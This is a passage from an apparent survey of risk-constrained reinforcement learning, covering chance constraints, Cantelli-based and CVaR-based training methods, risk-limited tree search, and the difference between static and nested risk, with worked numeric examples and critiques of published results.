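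Suppose the policy changes so that the motor idles at step 2 if it is hot with 1 unit left, and idling reduces the probability of another hot step from 0.5 to 0.2. The table entry for that case falls to 0.20, and the failure probability from a cool start falls to 0.02.

### Turning the table into a certificate

This calculation assumes that the designer knows the transition probabilities and that the remaining budget has only a few possible values. Lu and Yi remove both assumptions, and any resulting error overstates the probability of failure.

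The costs are discounted over an endless episode, so the remaining budget can take infinitely many values. The method stops the table after a fixed number of steps and reserves part of the budget for any later cost. It then divides the budget into small units, rounds the starting budget down to a whole number of units, and rounds each cost up. An episode that stays within the rounded budget also stays within the original one, so a policy that satisfies the rounded constraint satisfies the original constraint.

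This method counts some harmless episodes as failures. In one of their experiments, the budget is 0.30, of which 0.005 is set aside, the table covers 48 steps and the rounding unit is 0.0015. Rounding can add up to 48 × 0.0015 = 0.072 to the cost of an episode. An episode with a true cost just above 0.30 − 0.005 − 0.072 = 0.223 could therefore count as a failure if nearly every step had a small cost.

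When the transition probabilities are unknown, Lu and Yi sample n next states for every state-action pair. They then consider all distributions reasonably close to the observed frequencies, including those with outcomes that never appeared in the sample, and compute each table entry using the distribution that makes failure most likely. In the motor example, suppose the data show only that a cool motor becomes hot with probability between 0.05 and 0.15, and that a hot motor stays hot with probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The worst-case failure probability from a cool start is then 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09. The policy passes a 10% limit but would fail an 8% limit, even though its true failure probability is 5%.

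With high probability, the true transition probabilities all lie in their sets at the same time, and the bound then holds for every policy. This matters because a learner picks its policy after looking at the data. If it tested hundreds of policies on a small sample and kept the one with the fewest failures, that policy could just have been lucky. Lu and Yi's learner can search all the policies in the table's class with the same data and still rely on the bound.

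They tested the method on two small problems. In the first, an agent passes through eight states and chooses between a safe and a risky action in each. The risky action earns more reward but has a higher chance of leading to a bad state with a cost of 1. The agent may exceed a discounted budget of 0.50 in at most 13% of episodes. With 1,000 samples per state and action, the learner never returned a policy. With 2,000, it returned one in 30 of 150 trials, and with more, it returned one in every trial. Every policy it returned met the true limit. With 8 million samples, its average reward was 4.400, compared with 4.404 for the best possible deterministic policy.

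Lu and Yi compared this with a limit on expected cost that is strict enough to guarantee the chance constraint by Markov's inequality. The expected-cost budget is 0.13 × 0.50 = 0.065, and the reward under this limit was only 3.908. A visit to the bad state in the first few steps costs almost 1, twice the 0.50 threshold, so it adds almost as much to the mean as two failures that each cost 0.50.

Discounting hides late harm in a chance constraint too. With a discount factor of 0.95, a visit to the bad state at step 14 counts as 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49, which is within the budget, so the constraint ignores every visit from step 14 on.

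The second problem is a battery in a simulated power network with 14 nodes, where the probability of too much overload on the lines is limited to 15%. With 5,000 samples per state and action, the learner found the best of 145 candidate policies in all 60 trials. Limiting expected cost instead, even with full knowledge of the network, gave a reward only about 0.2% lower.

Lu and Yi prove how many samples the method needs, but they assume a solver that can find the best policy that passes the test. They show that finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard in general, and their experiments try all the candidates. The learner must also be able to sample from any state and action, which normally requires a simulator.

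For cases without such access, they also train a random policy by trial and error and then test it on new episodes. In the first problem, the trained policy failed in 12.62% of about 600,000 test episodes. Adding a safety margin of 0.175 percentage points gave 12.79%, which is below 13%, so the test accepted the policy. If the result had been above 13%, the algorithm would have returned no policy.

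### A gradient for staying safe

A robot controlled by a neural network policy has far too many possible states to list in a table. Its designers instead improve the policy using the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters increases a quantity fastest. A standard formula gives the gradient of expected total reward, but the probability of a safe episode is not a sum of rewards. In *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022) derived what they believe to be the first explicit formula for the gradient of that probability.

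Let G be 1 if every state in the episode is safe and 0 otherwise, so that the probability of a safe episode is E[G]. The parameters θ affect this probability only through the policy's action probabilities π(a | s), because the environment responds to actions in the same way whatever the parameters are. This gives

∇P(safe) = E[ G · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

The term ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) is the direction that makes the action taken at step t more likely. The formula averages these directions over safe episodes, and unsafe episodes contribute nothing. A learner can estimate the average from recorded episodes without a model of the environment. It can then use a multiplier to combine this gradient with the reward gradient. Chen and colleagues used the formula to train a policy for a navigation task.

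The sum of the directions averages to zero over all episodes, so the gradient also equals −E[(1 − G) · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]. In this form, only failed episodes contribute, and the update makes their actions less likely. This makes it clear that all the information about safety comes from the contrast between failed and safe episodes. If 1% of episodes fail, a batch of 100 has only one failure on average. A later paper by the same researchers introduced a version of the gradient with lower variance.

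That paper, by Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, also compares the direct limit with a limit of ε on the expected number of unsafe steps, which is stricter by the union bound. If V is the highest expected reward under that stricter limit and V* is the highest under the direct limit, their theorem states that

V ≤ V* ≤ V + λε · T/(T + 1),

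where T is the length of the episode and λ is the multiplier for the stricter limit.

Chen and colleagues describe this as a better trade-off between reward and safety. The left side shows that the direct limit is never worse, but the right side only caps the gain and doesn't show that there is one. The gain is zero if failure ends the episode and counts once, because the two limits are then identical. For the robot that gets stuck for 200 steps, the gain could be large, because the direct limit allows it to get stuck 200 times as often. The cap is proportional to ε, so it tends to be small for strict limits, but the researchers note that λ also depends on ε. The theorem also assumes that the network can represent every possible policy, or nearly so.

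### Bounding failure through the mean and variance

Tangri and Calliess avoid the yes-or-no signal altogether. Their method, Canary, limits the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the episode cost so that the probability of exceeding d cannot be more than ε, whatever the distribution looks like. It relies on Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any t > 0:

P(C ≥ μ + t) ≤ σ² / (σ² + t²).

To prove this, let X = C − μ, which has mean 0 and variance σ². For any u ≥ 0, every episode with X ≥ t also has (X + u)² ≥ (t + u)². By Markov's inequality, the probability that X ≥ t is at most E[(X + u)²]/(t + u)², which equals (σ² + u²)/(t + u)². This bound is lowest at u = σ²/t, where it equals σ²/(σ² + t²).

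Setting t = d − μ and requiring the bound to be at most ε gives the Cantelli constraint:

μ + σ · √(1/ε − 1) ≤ d.

At ε = 0.02, the square root is √49 = 7, so the mean must be at least 7 standard deviations below the budget. If costs followed a Gaussian distribution, 2.05 standard deviations would be enough. The difference between these two margins grows as ε gets smaller.

| Allowed failure probability ε | Standard deviations needed, any distribution | Standard deviations needed, Gaussian |
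|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.28 |
| 0.02 | 7.0 | 2.05 |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 2.33 |
| 0.001 | 31.6 | 3.09 |

For example, a policy with Gaussian costs, a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2 exceeds a budget of 25 in only 0.6% of episodes. The Cantelli constraint at ε = 0.02 still rejects it, because 20 + 7 × 2 = 34, which is over the budget. With the same standard deviation, the mean would have to fall to 11 to satisfy the constraint.

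Cantelli's inequality is the tightest possible bound that uses only the mean and variance, because some distributions reach it exactly. For example, a policy that incurs a cost of 50 in 2% of episodes and nothing otherwise has a mean cost of 1 and a standard deviation of 7. The inequality puts the probability of a cost of 50 or more at no more than 2%, which is the exact probability.

Any policy that meets the Cantelli constraint also meets a CVaR limit with the same ε and d, and therefore the chance constraint. The reverse isn't true, because the Cantelli constraint, like other limits on the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, can rule out a policy that never exceeds the budget.

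### How Canary trains a policy

Canary builds on CPO and its trust region, and CPO needs costs that add up over steps. The mean is a sum of this kind, but the variance depends on the square of the total cost. Tangri and Calliess split the square into one term per step. If yₜ is the cost incurred before step t, and costs are undiscounted, then

C² = Σ (cₜ² + 2yₜcₜ).

For costs of 1, 0 and 2, the total is 3 and its square is 9. The first step contributes 1, the second 0 and the third 2² + 2 × 1 × 2 = 8. Each step's contribution is called its augmented cost. It grows with the cost so far, so a unit of cost adds 1 at the start of an episode and 49 when the agent has incurred 24. The policy therefore gets a stronger signal as it approaches the budget. Canary adds the cost so far to the state and trains a second cost critic on the augmented cost.

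The variance is the expected value of C² minus μ². Since μ² is the square of an average, it can't be written as a sum over steps of one episode, so Canary calculates it from its estimate of the mean. To make the constraint smooth, Canary squares both sides, which gives σ²(1/ε − 1) ≤ (d − μ)². This squared form would also accept a policy with a mean far above the budget, so Canary needs a separate limit, μ ≤ d.

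Each update then has three cases:

- If some policy within the trust region meets both limits, Canary picks the one with the highest estimated reward.
- If the mean can come within budget but the Cantelli constraint can't be met, Canary ignores reward and reduces the violation of the Cantelli constraint as much as it can while keeping the mean within budget.
- If even the mean can't come within budget, Canary reduces the mean as much as possible.

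Tangri and Calliess prove a bound on how far an update in the first case can exceed the two limits. The bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor for cost. Their experiments use undiscounted costs (γ = 1), which makes 1/(1 − γ)² infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee there.

### Results on three simulated tasks

Tangri and Calliess tested Canary at ε = 0.02 on three tasks. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forward on a limited battery, and the cost is the energy it uses. In PointGoal, a robot drives to a target and avoids hazards. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a grid of 16 tiles, and each visit to an icy tile costs 1. They compared Canary with PPO, which has no cost limit; CPO with the yes-or-no cost; and two methods that limit CVaR, CPPO and CVaR-CPO. They trained each method 30 times with different random seeds.

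Each cell in the table gives the percentage of episodes over budget, then the percentage of training runs that kept this rate at or below 2%, then the reward. All the figures are averages over the second half of training.

| Method | EcoAnt (d = 150) | PointGoal (d = 100) | IcyLake (d = 5.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 0.2% / 100% / 81 | 1.1% / 87% / 4.0 | 1.6% / 87% / 0.67 |
| CPO, yes-or-no cost | 3.0% / 0% / 203 | 6.0% / 0% / 12.1 | 4.1% / 7% / 0.96 |
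| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% / 0% / 123 | 1.5% / 87% / 6.4 | 2.0% / 53% / 0.93 |
| CPPO | 4.8% / 3% / 48 | 4.5% / 47% / 7.3 | 35.4% / 0% / 1.0 |
| PPO, no limit | 69.4% / 0% / 1,321 | 51.2% / 0% / 69.0 | 30.8% / 0% / 1.0 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate in every task, and 82 of its 90 runs met the limit. It was much more reliable than the other methods on EcoAnt and IcyLake. But on PointGoal, CVaR-CPO was safe just as often and had a higher average reward, though the rewards varied a lot between runs.

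On EcoAnt, Canary earned only 6% as much reward as the method without a limit. Most of this loss comes from the task itself, since the other methods with a limit earned at most 15%. CPO earned two and a half times as much as Canary but went over budget in 3.0% of episodes, more than the allowed 2%. Every method trained with the same 2% threshold, so the results don't show whether CPO with a stricter threshold, such as 1%, would have met the limit and still earned more than Canary.

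Tangri and Calliess tuned the settings for each task only for CPPO, so the comparison doesn't favour their own method in that respect. On IcyLake, CPPO went over budget in 32% to 37% of episodes across the 12 settings they tried.

The Cantelli guarantee only partly explains the low violation rates. On EcoAnt and PointGoal, no run settled within the Cantelli constraint, which requires the mean to be at least 7 standard deviations below the budget. The mean was typically 6.1 standard deviations below it on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. At those distances, Cantelli's inequality guarantees violation rates of at most 2.6% and 3.8%. The measured rates were much lower because the inequality allows for worse distributions than the ones that occurred. In a separate test on IcyLake with several values of ε, violation rates settled at a quarter to half of the allowed rate.

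A Gaussian rule would be less conservative but would badly underestimate the risk. At 6.1 standard deviations, a Gaussian distribution predicts a violation rate of about one in a billion. The measured rate was about 2 million times higher than the Gaussian prediction on EcoAnt and about 30,000 times higher on PointGoal.

Tangri and Calliess list several limitations. The Cantelli constraint can reject policies that meet the chance constraint and earn more, and there may be no policy that meets it even when some policies meet the chance constraint. Their bound on violations during training ignores errors in the estimates of the mean, the variance and the value of each action. The method's main advantage is that its estimates stay stable when ε is very small, but this depends on most episodes having some cost. With energy use, every episode adds to the estimates of the mean and variance. If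 the only cost is a collision that happens in 1% of episodes, the estimates depend on the same few episodes as the yes-or-no signal.

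## How is a policy trained to limit the cost of its worst episodes?

A CVaR limit concerns only the worst episodes, and most methods for training a policy under one follow the pattern that Chow and colleagues set out. Their problem, written for a reward to maximise, is

maximise E[R] subject to CVaR(C; ε) ≤ d.

### Policy, threshold and price

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula writes CVaR as a minimum over a threshold η, and the best η is the VaR. The algorithm therefore adjusts three things: the policy's parameters θ, the threshold η and the Lagrange multiplier λ. It combines them in one function, the Lagrangian:

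L = −E[R] + λ · (η + E[(C − η)⁺]/ε − d).

After each batch of episodes, the algorithm changes θ and η to lower L, and λ to raise it. Each change follows a slope that it estimates from the batch:

- The slope for η is λ · (1 − P(C ≥ η)/ε). The threshold rises while more than a fraction ε of episodes cost η or more, and falls while fewer do, so it follows the VaR of the current policy.
- The slope for λ is the estimated CVaR minus the budget, so the price rises while the worst episodes cost too much on average.
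- For θ, each episode gets the weight R − (λ/ε)(C − η)⁺. The update makes the actions of episodes with high weights more likely and those of episodes with low weights less likely.

### One update on ten episodes

Suppose ten episodes cost 0, 0, 2, 6, 10, 14, 18, 22, 48 and 80, and each earns a reward of 50. The tail fraction ε is 0.2 and the budget is 25. The mean cost of 20 is within the budget, but the two worst episodes average 64. The threshold is currently 20 and the Lagrange multiplier is 0.4, so each unit of cost above 20 reduces an episode's weight by 0.4/0.2 = 2.

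| Episode cost | Excess over 20 | Penalty | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 18 (seven episodes) | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 22 | 2 | 4 | 46 |
| 48 | 28 | 56 | −6 |
| 80 | 60 | 120 | −70 |

Only differences between the weights matter, because the gradient directions average to zero. The average weight is 32, so the update pushes the policy toward each of the seven low-cost episodes with a strength of 18, and away from the two worst with strengths of 38 and 102.

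Three episodes in ten cost at least 20, so the slope for the threshold is 0.4 × (1 − 0.3/0.2) = −0.2. With a step size of 20, the threshold rises by 4 to 24. If the next ten episodes have the same costs as these, the threshold will stay at 24, because exactly a fifth of them cost 24 or more.

The average excess is 9, so the CVaR estimate is 20 + 9/0.2 = 65. This is slightly above the true 64 because the threshold was not yet at its best value. The estimate is 40 over budget, so a step size of 0.001 raises the Lagrange multiplier from 0.40 to 0.44. Under a limit on expected cost, the same ten episodes would lower the multiplier, since their mean cost is 5 under budget.

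### What the convergence proof covers

Chow and colleagues use step sizes that shrink over time, with the threshold updated fastest, the policy more slowly and the penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) slowest. In their proof, they can then treat the threshold as already correct for the current policy, and the policy as already adapted to the current penalty weight. If the environment has finitely many states and actions, episodes have a maximum length and some policy stays strictly below the limit, the algorithm converges with probability one to a locally optimal policy. No small change improves such a policy, but a very different one may be much better.

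In one experiment by Chow and colleagues, a buyer has 20 steps to purchase goods whose price either doubles, with probability 0.65, or halves at each step. The buyer minimises the average purchase cost while keeping the average of the worst 5% of costs, the CVaR, at or below 3. Without the limit, the average cost was 1.18 and the CVaR was 4.46. With it, both were 2.00, so the buyer paid 70% more on average and the CVaR was a third below the limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this gap to local optimality.

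They suggest combining the two policies to use it up. But choosing between policies at random gives a CVaR at least as high as the weighted average of their CVaRs, so the buyer could use the unlimited policy in at most 41% of episodes. The average cost would then be at least 1.66.

In a second experiment, a simulator built from a large company's web data showed advertisements to users over 15 steps, with a limit requiring the worst 5% of users to average at least 0.12 clicks. The limit raised that average from 0.037 to 0.126 but reduced clicks across all users by 28%.

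Chow and colleagues also give a version that learns after every step instead of after every episode. It adds to the state how much of η remains after the costs so far. When the episode ends, it adds a cost of λ/ε for each unit by which the total cost exceeds η, so a critic can predict the tail penalty like any other cost. In the buying task, the two variants of this version reached a CVaR of about 2.2 at an average cost of about 1.33, much better than the first algorithm's results.

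### Episodes that teach nothing about cost

In the ten-episode example, seven episodes had no penalty. With ε = 0.05 and a batch of 100, the learner has only about five episodes from which to learn how to reduce the tail, and the other 95 serve only as a contrast. With ε = 0.01, a single episode determines the part of the update that reduces the tail. Tangri and Calliess call such gradients fragile, which is one reason their own method uses the mean and variance of the whole batch. Chow and colleagues used 500,000 sampled episodes in the buying task, which is possible only in a fast simulator.

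The problem is worse when every episode in the tail has the same reward. Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, studied this case for methods that maximise the average reward of the worst episodes, such as the one *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023) credits to Tamar and colleagues (2015). Suppose a robot reaches its goal in 3 episodes out of 100, earning a reward of 100 each time and 0 in the other episodes. At ε = 0.05, the tail is the five worst episodes. They all have a reward of 0, so the threshold is also 0. No episode falls below the threshold, so every weight is zero and the policy doesn't change. The three successes have no effect on training, and neither do any in the next batch. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success", and the flat tail that causes it a "tail barrier".

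A method that limits CVaR while maximising expected reward still learns from rewarding episodes, but the same problem can stop it learning from low-cost ones. Suppose a robot spends all 1,000 steps in a forbidden zone in 97 episodes out of 100, and leaves at once in the other 3. The VaR is 1,000, so once the threshold η reaches that value, no episode exceeds it. The multiplier λ keeps rising because the CVaR is 975 over budget, but the penalty it multiplies is zero for every episode. A limit on expected cost avoids this problem, because each of the 97 bad episodes gets a penalty of 1,000λ and the 3 good ones get none. A slower threshold would also help, since at η = 500 the 97 episodes would still exceed it by 500, but the convergence proof relies on the threshold moving fast.

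Greenberg and colleagues propose an algorithm called CeSoR (Cross-entropy Soft-Risk). It starts with a large tail fraction and shrinks it to ε during training, so that early updates use successful episodes as well. It also samples difficult conditions more often, so that more of each batch falls in the tail. This sampling requires control over the conditions, which a designer usually has only in simulation.

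### Spectral measures

A spectral measure, which is a weighted average of CVaRs at several tail fractions, can keep some signal from every episode throughout training. If a designer limits the average of the expected cost and the CVaR at ε = 0.1, each unit of cost counts 0.5, and each unit above the threshold counts another 5. This restores a useful signal for the robot in the forbidden zone. However, the guarantee is weaker, because when costs are never negative, a limit of 25 on this average ensures only that CVaR is at most 50.

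Training uses the same Lagrangian but needs one threshold for each CVaR in the average. *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025) develops a method for training with spectral measures, either by trial and error or from a fixed set of recorded data. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) applies spectral risk control to language models that learn from human feedback. *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) minimises a spectral measure instead of limiting it, and its algorithm applies the measure again at every step.

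### Keeping each update small

The basic algorithm doesn't restrict how far one update can change the policy, so one extreme episode in a batch can change it a lot. Ying and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, therefore combined the threshold and Lagrange multiplier updates with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much an update can gain by changing an action's probability. Their method, CPPO, sets a minimum for the average total reward of the worst episodes instead of limiting a separate cost, so it covers harm only as far as harm reduces reward. It also resets that minimum after each batch based on the latest rewards, so the designer has no fixed limit to check the final policy against.

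Trust-region methods build on CPO. According to *TRC* (2023), CPO estimates a new policy's cost from the old policy's episodes. It starts with the old policy's expected cost and adds a correction that gives more weight to the cost effects of actions the new policy takes more often. CPO then approximates reward and cost with linear functions and the distance between the policies with a quadratic function, which gives a small problem that it can solve at every update.

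This estimate needs a cost that adds up over steps, and CVaR does not add up this way. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes two solutions. TRC replaces CVaR with an upper bound that fits the trust-region calculation. CVaR-CPO adds the remaining part of the threshold to the state, as Chow and colleagues do, and learns the distribution of costs with a distributional critic. Both are on-policy, so they learn only from episodes of the current policy and discard older ones, which is a serious drawback when few episodes reach the tail.

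He and colleagues built VIA, an off-policy method that also learns from stored episodes of earlier policies. In ten robot navigation scenarios, VIA reached the goal in 98.3% of runs and collided in 1.7%. CVaR-CPO reached the goal in 76% and collided in 24%, while RCPO, which limits only expected cost, reached it in 90% and collided in 4%. So limiting the tail of the cost distribution didn't by itself make a policy safer than limiting the mean, and how each method used its data probably mattered more. The comparison lists each method's average cost but not its CVaR, which VIA is supposed to limit.

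### Oscillating prices and thresholds

The penalty weight on cost responds to past violations. It keeps rising while the policy is still adapting to earlier increases, so it ends up too high and the policy becomes too cautious. The weight then falls too far and the violations return. CVaR adds a second source of instability because its threshold moves at the same time. With ten episodes and ε = 0.05, the measured fraction of episodes above the threshold is always a multiple of 10%, so it can never equal 5%. The slope for the threshold is therefore never zero, and the threshold keeps jumping unless the step size shrinks.

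The size of these jumps also depends on the price. Written out, Chow and colleagues' update for the threshold is

η ← η + step size · (λ/ε) · (measured fraction − ε).

At λ = 10 and ε = 0.05, the factor λ/ε is 200, so the threshold moves in larger jumps as λ rises. At λ = 0, the threshold doesn't move, and it may be badly out of date by the time λ rises again. To reduce oscillation, He et al. remove the factor λ/ε and start the threshold at the VaR of some trial episodes.

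The paper's update for the Lagrange multiplier is harder to justify. The critic's estimates are less reliable on data from older policies, so the update compares the budget with the threshold plus the average episode cost, instead of the threshold plus the scaled excess. For the one-in-ten policy at ε = 0.1, the threshold can settle just above 0, and adding the mean cost of 10 gives about 10. With a budget of 25, the multiplier falls even though the policy's CVaR is 100.

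There are other ways to stabilize the Lagrange multiplier, which sets how heavily cost is penalized. Chow and colleagues update it more slowly than the policy and the threshold. Trust-region methods such as CPO recompute the trade-off between reward and cost at each update, so no old multiplier carries over. Lee and colleagues train the policy almost to its optimum before each change in the multiplier, which is stable but takes a lot of computation. They report that with well-tuned step sizes, the multiplier and threshold still oscillate, but around steady values.

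### Limiting the worst steps instead of the worst episodes

Lee and colleagues measure risk on single steps rather than episode totals. If we stopped each episode at a random step, choosing step t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, and recorded the cost at that step, their CVaR would be the average of the highest fraction ε of the recorded costs.

The difference matters even for simple policies. Ignoring discounting, suppose that every episode has 1,000 steps and that ε is 0.1:

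| Policy | CVaR of step cost | CVaR of episode cost |
|---|---|---|
| Costs 0.1 at every step | 0.1 | 100 |
| Costs 1 at 100 steps of every episode | 1 | 100 |
| Costs 1 at every step in a tenth of episodes, otherwise nothing | 1 | 1,000 |

A limit on the cost of each step distinguishes the first two policies, which is useful if the harm comes from peaks, such as moments of excessive speed. It does not distinguish the last two, although the third concentrates all its harm in a few disastrous episodes.

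Lee and colleagues point out that for small ε, their measure is more sensitive than an expected discounted total to rare losses far in the future. The ε needed depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, step 500 makes up only about 0.007% of the recorded costs, and CVaR at ε = 0.1 can raise this weight at most tenfold.

Working with steps is mathematically convenient because, for a fixed threshold η, replacing each step cost c with η + (c − η)⁺/ε gives an ordinary constrained MDP with a limit on expected cost. Paternain and colleagues proved in 2019 that such problems have no duality gap, meaning that the best reward under the limit equals the best value the learner can reach when cost is instead penalized with a suitably chosen weight. The proof requires bounded rewards and a policy whose expected cost is strictly below the limit.

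Lee and colleagues extend this to the search over η, provided that such a policy exists for every threshold in some range that includes the best one. For a neural network policy, a small gap remains, proportional to the network's approximation error divided by 1 − γ, which multiplies the error by 100 at γ = 0.99. Nobody knows the range in advance, so in practice the algorithm starts from a guess and searches. If it leaves the range, the solution may be only approximate. It is an open question whether the result holds without this condition.

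Lee and colleagues criticise Chow and colleagues for showing no meaningful relation between the Lagrangian problem and the original one. This criticism is slightly too strong, because Chow and colleagues do show that a local saddle point of the Lagrangian gives a locally optimal policy. But they do not rule out a gap between the two problems. Lee and colleagues' argument might also work for episode totals, because the expected excess over a fixed η is an ordinary expected cost once the state includes how much of η remains.

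In each round, their algorithm uses a standard learner such as PPO to find a good policy for the current penalty weight and threshold, runs one or more episodes, and then adjusts both values slightly. In the worst case, the number of rounds grows as the inverse eighth power of the allowed error, so halving the error could take up to 256 times as many rounds, and each round requires solving a learning problem.

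They tested it on four Safety-Gymnasium navigation tasks, with random noise added to the robot's actions. Average cost was 0 in all four tasks, compared with 38 to 207 for ordinary PPO. Reward fell from 24.3 to 2.6 in the Button task and from 60.2 to 39.2 in Circle, but rose from 0.9 to 2.4 in Push. These averages cover only the last ten episodes, too few to rule out rare failures. A policy that fails in a quarter of episodes has about a 6% chance of completing ten episodes in a row without a failure.

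### Planning with a tail limit

The methods above train a policy before it acts. Monte Carlo tree search instead plans at the moment of decision. It simulates many possible futures, arranges them in a tree, and at each state tries the action with the best estimated reward plus a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, subtract a penalty from this score:

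λ · (estimated CVaR + caution margin − remaining budget).

The planner assumes that an action is riskier than it has looked so far, by a caution margin that shrinks as the search tries the action more often. Each state in the tree has its own cost penalty and remaining budget. When the planner chooses an action, it subtracts the action's estimated CVaR from the budget instead of the cost actually incurred, so a plan can use up its budget before any harm occurs.

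Their safety theorem states how often the search must visit each state. For one cost, the true CVaR exceeds the budget by at most κ, with probability 1 − δ, after

4 · ln(2/δ) / (ε²κ²)

visits. With ε = 0.1, κ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 148,000 visits per state. The theorem also assumes that the estimated CVaR is already within budget. It therefore limits the error of the estimate but doesn't show that the search will find a safe plan.

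The estimate can also be wrong because the simulator is inaccurate. A second version, W-MCTS, adds a further margin proportional to ε₀/√N, where N is the number of visits to a state and ε₀ represents the simulator's initial error. The designer must choose ε₀ without knowing that error. If the estimate plus this margin is within budget, the true CVaR is too, with a probability of at least roughly 1 − 2exp(−2ε₀²) in a long search. That is 73% for ε₀ = 1 and 99.9% for ε₀ = 2.

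Zhang and colleagues tested both versions in four simulated driving scenarios with a planning horizon of 20 steps. On the highway, W-MCTS had a reward of 0.84 and a CVaR of 0.24 at ε = 0.1, compared with 0.41 and 0.70 for ordinary tree search. The gap in reward is suspicious. A limit can't raise the highest reachable reward, so ordinary tree search, which has no limit, must have stopped far from the best plan.

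The results also don't show clearly whether any method met the limit, which is 0.2 per step, or 4 over the 20 steps. Every reported CVaR is below 1. If the CVaRs are episode totals, even ordinary tree search is far within the limit. If they are averages per step, every method exceeds 0.2 in all four scenarios.

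## Should risk be measured once per episode or again at every step?

A limit on the CVaR of the total cost C uses static risk, which applies a risk measure once, to whole episodes. Nested risk applies the measure again at every step, to the cost that may still follow. The same policy can have a static risk of 10 and a nested risk of 100.

### Two brakes in a row

Suppose a robot's main brake fails with probability 0.1. If it fails, the robot tries a backup brake at the next step, which also fails with probability 0.1. If both fail, the robot crashes at a cost of 100. One episode in 100 ends in a crash, so crashes make up a tenth of the worst 10% of episodes, and the static CVaR at ε = 0.1 is 10.

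The nested calculation works backwards from the last step. After the main brake has failed, the probability of a crash is 0.1, so the worst tenth of outcomes are all crashes and the CVaR is 100. At the start, the main brake has a 0.1 probability of failing, so the failed state makes up the whole worst tenth of next states, and the nested CVaR is also 100.

Without a backup brake, a robot's static and nested CVaR are both 100. Adding the backup cuts static CVaR tenfold but leaves nested CVaR unchanged.

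Static and nested risk place different limits on the imaginary opponent from the dual reading of CVaR. Under static risk, it can make any set of episodes up to ten times as likely. Under nested risk, it can make any set of next states up to ten times as likely at every step, so two failures in a row can become 100 times as likely.

### A plan rejected halfway

Static CVaR is time-inconsistent, so the best plan at the start can look wrong halfway through, even if nothing unexpected has happened. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) contains an example that shows this when its rewards are restated as costs (100 minus the reward).

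A delivery robot's usual route costs 90 and is open with probability 0.5. If it is blocked, the robot can take a detour that always costs 100, or a shortcut that costs 150 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The designer wants the lowest CVaR at ε = 0.7.

| | Detour | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at the start | 97.1 | 107.1 |
| CVaR after finding the route blocked | 100 | 85.7 |

Judged by CVaR over the worst 70% of outcomes, the detour is better at the start, but the shortcut is better at the blockage. The shortcut succeeds in 30% of all episodes. At the start, these are the best 30% of outcomes, so they don't improve the CVaR. At the blockage, the shortcut succeeds with probability 0.6, and half of these successes fall within the worst 70% of the remaining possible outcomes, so they do improve it.

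Expected cost never reverses like this. The expected cost of an episode is the average of the expected costs from each possible next state, so improving the plan for one state always improves the whole plan. Backward induction depends on this property. Applied to CVaR, it would choose the shortcut at the blockage and give a CVaR of 107.1 when 97.1 was possible.

### Remembering the cost so far

Bäuerle and Ott (2011) made dynamic programming work for static CVaR by adding the cost so far to the state. The designer can then fix a threshold η in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula and minimise the expected excess over η by backward induction. The designer repeats this for other values of η and keeps the best result.

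For the delivery robot, the best threshold η is 90. At the blockage, the expected excess over η is 10 for the detour and 0.4 × 60 = 24 for the shortcut. The robot therefore takes the detour as planned, because it keeps the threshold from the start and does not recompute CVaR.

The cost so far can change the decision. If the robot had already incurred a cost of 30 before the blockage, and η were still 90, the expected excess would be 40 for the detour and 0.4 × 90 = 36 for the shortcut. The robot would therefore take the shortcut, despite its risk. Once its cost is above η, every further unit counts equally, so it minimises expected cost. This means a policy that minimises static CVaR can become less cautious after an episode has started to go badly.

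Chow and colleagues cite this work for the result that problems with a CVaR limit have an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the time step, the state and the accumulated cost. But a random policy can be better under such a limit. With a CVaR limit of 25 at ε = 0.1, the agent that randomly chooses the crash plan in 0.25% of episodes earns slightly more than any deterministic policy, which must always choose the harmless plan to stay within the limit.

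*Controlled Markov Processes with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs* (2015), which uses AVaR as another name for CVaR, extends the approach to endless episodes whose costs have no upper limit. The main drawback is the amount of computation. The accumulated cost can take any value, so a table of states becomes very large, and the designer must solve the problem again for each ε. The next section covers algorithms that track the remaining budget in a similar way.

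### The decomposition that failed

A tail fraction always lies between 0 and 1, which makes it easier to tabulate than accumulated cost. Yinlam Chow and three co-authors therefore proposed tracking the tail fraction in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015). They started from a formula that is correct for a fixed policy. If the next state is s with probability p(s), then

CVaR(C; ε) = max over w of Σ w(s) · CVaR(C given s; ε · w(s)/p(s)),

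where the shares w(s) add up to 1 and no tail fraction on the right exceeds 1. The worst ε of episodes contains a share w(s) from each next state, and those are the worst episodes from that state. For example, if the delivery robot always takes the shortcut and ε is 0.5, the worst half of episodes contains the 20% where the shortcut fails and another 30% where the route is open. The shares are 0.4 and 0.6, and the CVaR is 0.4 × 150 + 0.6 × 90 = 114.

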